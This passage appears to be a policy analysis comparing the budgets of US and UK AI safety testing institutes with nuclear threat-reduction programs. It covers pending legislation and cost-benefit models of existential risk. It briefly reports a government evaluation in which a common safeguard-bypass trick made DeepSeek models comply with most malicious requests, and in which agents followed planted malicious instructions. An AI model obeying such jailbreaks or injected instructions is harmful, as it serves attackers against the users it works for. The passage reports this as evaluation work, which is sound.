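A later summary by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency puts the chemical total at over 4,700 tons, including agent from Libya and Syria. It also lists civilian jobs for more than 22,000 former weapons scientists.

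The warhead figure is less certain than it looks. The agency says that destroying 2,531 missiles deactivated "up to" 7,616 associated warheads, so the number seems to be based on how many warheads the missiles could carry. A deactivated warhead is no longer mounted on a missile, but it may still be intact.

It is also hard to know how much dismantling would have happened without CTR. Russia had its own reasons to scrap old missiles, and in 2013 it took over the cost of dismantling its missiles, bombers and chemical weapons. The evidence for CTR is probably stronger in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, where the program helped remove every nuclear warhead and missile.

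The best-documented waste is a plant at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Russia had asked for help disposing of heptyl, a toxic rocket fuel drained from old missiles. In 1995 the Pentagon hired the company Thiokol to build the plant, which would turn 30,000 metric tons of heptyl into industrial solvent. When the plant was ready for testing in January 2002, too little heptyl was left to run it economically.

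Steensma (2003), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperative Threat Reduction and Non-Proliferation Programs*, told Congress that Russia had used the fuel for commercial space launches, a business it had entered under a 1993 agreement with the United States. Between January 1995 and June 2002, it launched 102 heptyl-fueled rockets, which burned an estimated 12,500 tons. Engine tests could have used an even larger amount.

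Russian officials told the Pentagon in 1992 that they planned to use some of the heptyl for launches, though they estimated that this would take only 3,000 tons. The project's yearly plans never listed this as a risk. The agreements didn't oblige Russia to supply any fuel, and they didn't let American inspectors check the military's storage tanks. The plant and its shipping cost $94.4 million, more than nine years of CAISI's appropriations. In 2003 the Pentagon approved dismantling the plant.

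A second project, for destroying solid-fuel rocket motors, got no further than design. Together the two failures cost nearly $200 million, less than 4% of the more than $5 billion that Congress had authorized for CTR by 2005. GAO found that the Pentagon didn't review projects after finishing them, so other failures could have gone unrecorded. GAO also found that key management posts were empty from 1998 to 2003, and the program had plenty of money in those years.

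### What the AI institutes have produced

AISI's most visible results appear in the "model cards" or "system cards" that developers usually publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

The cards show that AISI found flaws and that the companies took them seriously enough to report them. The cards are weaker evidence that AISI's work changed a release, because a company can mention a flaw without fully fixing it and chooses which findings to include.

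Two American releases did change in 2026, but CAISSI had little to do with either. The administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISSI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, but Transformer reports that the decision came from a contest among people close to the president, and the test results apparently had little influence.

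CAISI's published work included some substantial testing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents based on that model were also 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

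That evaluation helps anyone deciding which model to build on. But it also compared the models' prices and their repetition of Chinese government narratives, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that American AI "dominates". Some of CAISI's $10 million therefore pays for work on economic competition.

In June 2026, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISSI to halt its public model assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISSI kept testing models internally. By November it still hadn't resumed publishing, Associated Press reported, although members of Congress had been asking why since August.

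There can be good reasons to keep a test result secret, since a report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But outsiders now have no way to judge what CAISSI's money buys. CTR's scorecard was imperfect, but a critic could check it against targets and site visits.

### Four reasons to discount the gap

An AI institute should cost less than a program that dismantles submarines, because testing software doesn't require building a plant to destroy weapons. This is probably the best explanation for part of the gap.

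The institutes may still need more money. If a dollar of testing prevents more harm than a dollar of dismantling, that is a reason to buy more testing until the useful projects run out. The Alignment Project provides some evidence that useful projects remain. It shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. At the average award of £450,000, the other 41 would have cost about £18 million. Some of them presumably fell short on quality, so the good work left unfunded in that round would probably have cost between a few million pounds and £18 million. That is large compared with CAISI's budget but tiny compared with DARPA's.

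**The shortage is of people, not money.** Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that experts in testing AI are hard to recruit because they can easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop). If such experts are scarce, a larger budget may only move them from one employer to another.

Kratsios drew a different conclusion, saying that CAISI needs to bring in talented people for temporary "tours of duty", which "does require resources". Money would help, but the institute's other troubles in 2026 had little to do with pay. The White House removed a director four days into the job, and a higher salary would not make that risk attractive to the next candidate.

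How fast an institute can grow is a more serious limit. Suppose CAISSI starts with 30 technical staff and increases them by half each year, which would be quick for a government office. At $0.6 million per head, it could use this much through its own staff:

| Year | Technical staff | Money it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | $18 million |
| 1 | 45 | $27 million |
| 2 | 68 | $41 million |
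| 3 | 101 | $61 million |

On these assumptions, $100 million in the first year would be almost four times what the institute could use in-house. NIST's record supports this, since it left a quarter of its 2025 AI money uncommitted that year. CTR also struggled to spend its early funding.

An institute doesn't have to spend everything in-house, as ARPA's early years showed. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, so outside researchers seem to want the work. An institute could spend money faster through grants to them than through hiring, although grants wouldn't help much with testing unreleased models, which companies may want to share with only a few trusted people. A few years of steady growth, with part of the money going to outside research, therefore seems more sensible than a single large increase.

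**Companies and philanthropists already pay for AI safety work.** The big AI developers have their own safety teams, and foundations fund independent researchers. The spending ratios leave out this money.

The only firm figures are for contributions to public programs. In 2025 the Alignment Project offered up to £5 million (about $7 million) in cloud credits. In 2026 OpenAI gave the project £5.6 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic promised the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, for a 2026 total of up to about $275 million. Most of the increase is model credits for a biosecurity project, valued at list price.

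Developers don't publish comparable safety budgets, so any estimate of total private spending in 2025 or 2026 has to multiply a guessed number of people by a guessed cost per person. For example, 500 people at $0.6 million each would come to $300 million a year, and 1,500 people at $1 million each, including their computing, would come to $1.5 billion. These assumptions were chosen to show the scale and can't show whether spending rose between the two years.

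The next table adds each total to the narrow American count of $15 million.

| US budget, fiscal 2026 | Ratio to public money alone | Ratio with $300 million private | Ratio with $1.5 billion private |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR | 19 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| DNN | 158 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| DARPA | 288 | 14 | 2.9 |

If private spending is anywhere in this range, counting it would change the comparison more than any other adjustment, and AI safety would have more money than CTR. This is the strongest objection to the headline ratios.

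Simply adding private spending to the government total has two problems, though. First, nuclear plant operators also pay for guards and fences, which the threat-reduction figures leave out, so a fair comparison would need private money on both sides. Second, much company safety work also improves the product. Training a model not to leak customers' data makes it safer and easier to sell, so a company will fund that without help. It has less reason to fund work that mainly protects people who aren't its customers, or that might show its next model shouldn't be released. The case for public money depends on this kind of work, and nobody has published an estimate of its share of private spending.

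**Defense budgets serve many purposes.** In its 2025 report, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) quotes General Dan Caine calling it the world's leading expert on "deeply buried underground targets", and its engineers update the tools that commanders use to choose weapons against them. This work is very different from preventing accidents. Even DNN lists support for American nuclear exports among its aims.

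The American gap shrinks a good deal but remains when we count only the closest budget lines and then discount them. CTR and the three closest DNN programs have $1,348 million, 135 times CAISI's budget. The ratio is 67 if only half of that money goes to prevention, and 27 if only a fifth does.

The same discounts matter more for AISI, because they cut its ratio from 17 to about 8 or 3. CAISI's comparison of Chinese and American models would also justify discounting the AI budgets somewhat, which would raise the ratios again.

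### What companies may not supply

The opposing argument is that the institutes need more money than the ratios suggest, because a tester that depends on the companies it tests is a weak check on them. The big developers have been promoting independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press notes that the developers can limit those firms' access and do without their evaluations. The AP compares this with car safety, where the government crashes the cars itself, publishes the results and sets binding standards. CAISSI still tests AI models itself, but it no longer publishes the results and cannot set binding standards.

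Independent testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. To find serious mistakes made along the way, testers have to examine every step. That takes more staff time, more computing and access to records that the company may hold.

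The system cards support this argument. If AISI found vulnerabilities that the developers' own testers had missed, public testing adds something that company spending didn't buy. The cards don't include the number of AISI's findings that the companies already knew about, which would settle the question.

Computing may be the most expensive part. The AI Biosecurity Lab's credits are donated by two of the companies whose models it will presumably use. Buying even a tenth of them at list price would take a fifth of the lab's cash. Relying on the donation gives the lab some reason not to annoy the donors, although the government could reduce the problem by buying from several suppliers.

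Yet even ten times the budget wouldn't have prevented CAISSI's main loss of independence in 2026. The White House stopped its reports, had it take down an announcement about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and later asked its officials to report informally to a White House office. A law that set out its duties, including a duty to publish, would probably do more for its independence than a larger appropriation.

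OpenAI has lobbied for a stronger CAISSI. It may value competent testing, or it may prefer a friendly civilian office with no power over releases to security agencies that could block them. Transformer, which also wants a stronger CAISSI, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds AI safety work. That doesn't make its reporting wrong, but most of the people arguing for more money have a stake in the outcome.

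### Evidence that more money reduces risk

Tracking flaws from discovery to repair would give better evidence than counting tested models, because an institute could test many models and find nothing that matters. For each model, an institute could record how many serious flaws it found, how many of those the developer already knew about, how many the developer fixed before release, and how many further flaws other people found later. It could publish the totals without describing the flaws, which would answer most of the security objection.

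The effect of money would be easier to measure if a developer, or a separate government team, hid known flaws in a model and counted how many the testers caught with different budgets. If testers caught 60% of the flaws and developers fixed half of those, testing would remove 30% of the flaws.

| Change | Share caught | Share of those fixed | Flaws removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 30% |
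| Double the testing budget | 75% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Require developers to fix what testers report | 60% | 100% | 60% |

In this invented example, a rule that costs the institute almost nothing does four times as much good as doubling its budget. If testers instead caught only 10% of flaws and developers already fixed nearly all of those, doubling the budget would be much better than the rule. Nobody has published the share of flaws caught or the share fixed for AISI or CAISI.

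If the extra £120 million in British funding raises AISI's budget from £60 million to £100 million in April 2027, the institute could run the same planted-flaw exercise before and after the increase to see what the money buys. The models will have changed by then, so the planted flaws would have to be similarly difficult both times, and the testers couldn't be told in advance which models contain them.

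## How far proposed increases would close the gap

Britain has already decided to raise AISI's budget. In the United States, none of the larger sums proposed had become law by 1 December 2026. The biggest proposal would allow CAISSI $100 million a year, ten times its present ceiling, but DARPA would still have about 43 times as much. The draft legislation and press reports from the summer call CAISSI by its earlier name, CAISI.

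### The bills and where they stand

The $100 million comes from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would authorize that amount for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029 and let the institute charge fees to large developers and their auditors. CAISSI's duties would also grow to include licensing the private organizations that audit developers and receiving reports of serious incidents, some of them due within 24 hours.

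Congress can't pass the June discussion draft unless it is introduced as a bill. On 23 July the two sponsors introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Capitol Releases. The announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), includes no funding figure. In late November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti still attached $100 million a year to the summer's legislation in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, but the figure and the years match the June draft, which is the safer source to cite.

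Vedomosti reported that Obernolte hopes to pass the legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Trahan may go ahead without him. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she is reworking the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. She published an outline on 19 November, but a week later there was still no bill text (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

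The House Science Committee's bill, H.R. 9363, has advanced further but would authorize less money. The committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) authorizes $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, but the whole section expires five years after enactment. If the bill became law this December, the section would expire less than three months into fiscal 2032.

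The $20 million is also less than the $27 million the president requested for 2027. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient", and in July he told a hearing that the institute would probably need close to $100 million a year (FedScoop).

The bill would also let the institute pay up to 15 experts far above normal government rates, and Obernolte offered and withdrew an amendment to remove that cap too. The Commerce Department would have to send Congress a yearly report on the institute's budget, goals and performance measures, which would provide several figures that now have to be inferred. Publishing test results would remain optional.

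An authorization provides no money. Congress has funded CAISI for three years without passing a law to establish it, and it could also authorize $100 million and then appropriate only $10 million. The spending bills matter more for 2027, and they would provide less money.

The House bill has $725 million for NIST's research programs, $119 million below 2026. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, lists no separate amount for CAISSI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) is a draft dated 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it is meant to fund. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists artificial intelligence among the research fields the bill supports and gives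 a total of $81.06 billion, compared with $80 billion in the House bill. CAISSI's ceiling for 2026 appeared in the statement that accompanied the final law, so the amount for 2027 won't be firm until the two chambers agree on one.

Congress may not agree on a budget soon. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reported that in late November Congress hadn't settled the overall totals, and the White House was already asking for exemptions in the next stopgap. These included exemptions for munitions, a new battleship and the Golden Dome missile shield. Unless CAISI also gets an exemption, its budget would stay near $10 million for as long as stopgaps last.

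The defense authorization bill seems unlikely to add much money for AI safety. The main AI measures lawmakers want to attach to it would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Lau et al.). Senators Schiff and Banks offered an amendment on sharing information about AI security risks, but the Senate set it aside for possible later action (Congressional Record).

The incoming Congress is harder to predict. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, while the White House stays Republican. Bills that haven't passed by January will have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reviews the current proposals, which mostly concern government powers. Senator Mark Warner wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models. The FRONTIER Act would let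 the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", a finding that would require technical work. Adding duties without increasing a $10 million budget would leave less money for existing ones.

### The ratios after an increase

The table shows the 2026 budgets of DARPA ($4,322 million) and Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN, $2,367 million) divided by each possible budget for CAISSI. The middle two rows apply only if Congress appropriates all the funding in the bill or the request, and the last row only if it appropriates all the funding in the June draft.

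| CAISSI's yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | DARPA ÷ CAISSI | DNN ÷ CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 2026 ceiling, or a stopgap | 432 | 237 |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 216 | 118 |
| $27 million | President's 2027 request | 160 | 88 |
| $100 million | Great American AI Act draft | 43 | 24 |

Raising CAISSI's budget by $90 million, to $100 million, would close 2% of its dollar gap with DARPA. On a logarithmic scale, the increase would close one of the 2.6 orders of magnitude between them, or 38% of the gap. The logarithmic measure is better for comparing priorities, while the dollar measure shows how small the increase is relative to DARPA's budget.

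If Congress also granted the 2027 defense requests, DARPA would have 50 times as much as a $100 million CAISSI, and DNN would still have 24 times as much, or 21 times under the House's lower figure. The final defense budgets may be smaller than requested, since Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, expects a total closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.45 trillion the administration wants (Defense Daily).

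A $100 million budget would bring CAISSI much closer to Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) than to DARPA. CTR's 2026 budget of $283 million would be 2.8 times as large, and its 2027 request 2.2 times. CAISSI would need $432 million to bring DARPA's budget down to ten times its own. At $100 million, it would have about three-quarters of what AISI may get from 2027–28, including AISI's October addition.

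Nobody seems to have derived the $100 million from an estimate of the work needed. Obernolte said in June that it wasn't yet possible to know the right amount, and the coalition that wrote to appropriators in April asked for an increase without naming a sum (ARI). ARPA's first full budget and CTR's $400 million a year were also round numbers. Economists and philosophers have instead tried to calculate a figure from the size of the danger, and their answers are in the billions of dollars.

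### Jones's model of spending on existential risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This value is around $10 million and is based on what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. At that value, a person would pay $100,000, more than a year of US output per person, to avoid a 1% chance of death. If the danger falls within the next decade or two, spreading that payment over the period would take roughly 5–10% of income a year, provided that the money removed the risk completely.

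He also uses Covid-19 as a check. The United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts put the risk from advanced AI at least that high.

The model drops the assumption that money removes all the risk. In simplified form, a household with income y spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The chance of catastrophe, δ(x), falls as x rises, and V is the value of the future if the household survives to enjoy it. The household chooses x to maximize

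u(y − x) + β(1 − δ(x))V

where u is the benefit of consumption and β discounts the future. The best choice satisfies

u′(y − x) = −βδ′(x)V

Spending on reducing AI risk should rise until the last dollar does only as much good by lowering the risk as it would have done as consumption. If even the first dollar lowers the risk so little that it would be worth more as consumption, the best amount is zero. Jones finds that, across the values he considers plausible, spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified, even if people give no weight to future generations.

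One percent of US GDP is about $320 billion, or 3,200 times the $100 million proposal and 74 times DARPA's budget. That sum would cover everything that lowers the risk, by companies as well as governments, not just a testing office. The Covid comparison suggests that it would also include output lost from slowing down.

The result is sensitive to when the danger comes. The next table applies Jones's valuation to the forecasts used earlier for risk adjustment, which spread the risk evenly to 2100. It assumes 340 million Americans, a value of $10 million each, and a "catastrophe" that kills a tenth of them. The last two columns are upper limits because they assume the money eliminates the risk.

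| Forecast | Yearly risk to one American | Most worth paying per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 2026, slow AI progress | 0.0027% | $92 billion | 0.3% |
| Superforecasters 2022, extinction | 0.005% | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Experts 2026, rapid AI progress | 0.014% | $480 billion | 1.5% |
| Experts 2022, extinction | 0.039% | $1,330 billion | 4.1% |

Only the lower two rows reach 1% of GDP, and the money would have to remove about two-thirds of the risk in one and a quarter in the other. Jones gets higher numbers by assuming that the danger is concentrated in the near future. A 1% risk over ten years is 0.1% a year, seven times the annual risk in the third row. If the danger is spread over a century, the same method would give a smaller budget.

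The $100 million proposal needs a far smaller reduction in risk to justify it. Using the figures in the first row, it would pay for itself by removing about 1/900 of the risk.

The model is open to serious objections. Nobody has measured how much risk falls per dollar, which determines whether the best budget is very large or zero. The value of a statistical life comes from small risks to individuals, so applying it to a risk that everyone dies at once is a long extrapolation. The Covid figure is also weak evidence of what people would choose to pay, because some of the lost output came from the disease itself and governments made many of the choices in a hurry. Downes and Hobbs's argument against putting numbers on unprecedented events applies to every probability in the model.

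### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that the cost-benefit analysis US agencies already use supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even when it counts only benefits to people alive today.

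"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" argues that measures costing up to about $400 billion could cut the risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. A cut of that size would avoid 340,000 expected American deaths, worth about $4 trillion before discounting at the US Transportation Department's value of $11.8 million per statistical life. The measures would break even if they achieved roughly a tenth of the assumed reduction in risk.

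Spread over ten years, $400 billion is $40 billion a year, about nine times DARPA's budget and 400 times the $100 million proposal. The money would cover several dangers, so AI would get only part of it. A quarter, for example, would be $10 billion a year.

Shulman and Thornley are partly arguing with longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Taken alone, that view could justify extreme sacrifices by people living now, which voters would reject. Shulman and Thornley think a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would remove almost as much risk and could keep public support.

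The weak point is the 0.1-point figure, which is a judgment about a whole package with no trial or track record. The underlying risk estimates also rely on people who already take these dangers seriously. An agency proposing a road safety rule would normally have to show some evidence that the rule reduces deaths. The valuation also leaves out foreigners, although a US program that made AI safer would protect them too. Counting them would raise the estimated benefits, but because the protection crosses borders, each government has a reason to wait for another to pay.

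Both models support increasing spending more strongly than they support any particular amount. The $100 million proposal would be justified under either model even if spending were far less effective than the papers assume, but the case for going from there to $10 billion or $320 billion depends on effects that nobody has observed.

### Reasons for keeping public budgets small

Open opposition to a bigger CAISI budget seems rare in Congress. The senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million amendment. Its Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supports more than $20 million but didn't want the $100 million figure to "undermine future progress on the bill" (Roll Call).

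The resistance is mostly about what else would have to be cut. Taking an extra $90 million for CAISSI out of the House's $725 million for NIST research would move an eighth of that money away from other laboratory work, on top of the cut already planned. But Congress can find money in the Commerce Department for tasks it considers urgent. The same House bill gives the department's export control bureau an extra $215 million, more than twice the CAISSI increase.

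A second argument is that the companies should pay. The June draft combined its $100 million with fees and compulsory private audits, and people who think developers create the risk have reason to prefer the fees. But fees may raise little money, and they would make the institute's budget depend on the companies it tests.

Others think testing is the wrong approach. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would let the Homeland Security Department order AI systems slowed or shut down. People who favor these measures may also support a larger CAISSI, but they aren't relying on its budget.

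People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe have the strongest reason to reject the proposed increases. If AI causes about two deaths a year, as the earlier skeptical estimate assumes, the value of a statistical life would justify spending at most $20 million a year, the amount in H.R. 9363. That limit excludes property damage. The events behind the estimate have a 3.9% chance of happening each year. If only a tenth of them did $100 billion in damage, the expected loss would be $390 million a year, and a $100 million institute would have to prevent about a quarter of it to break even.
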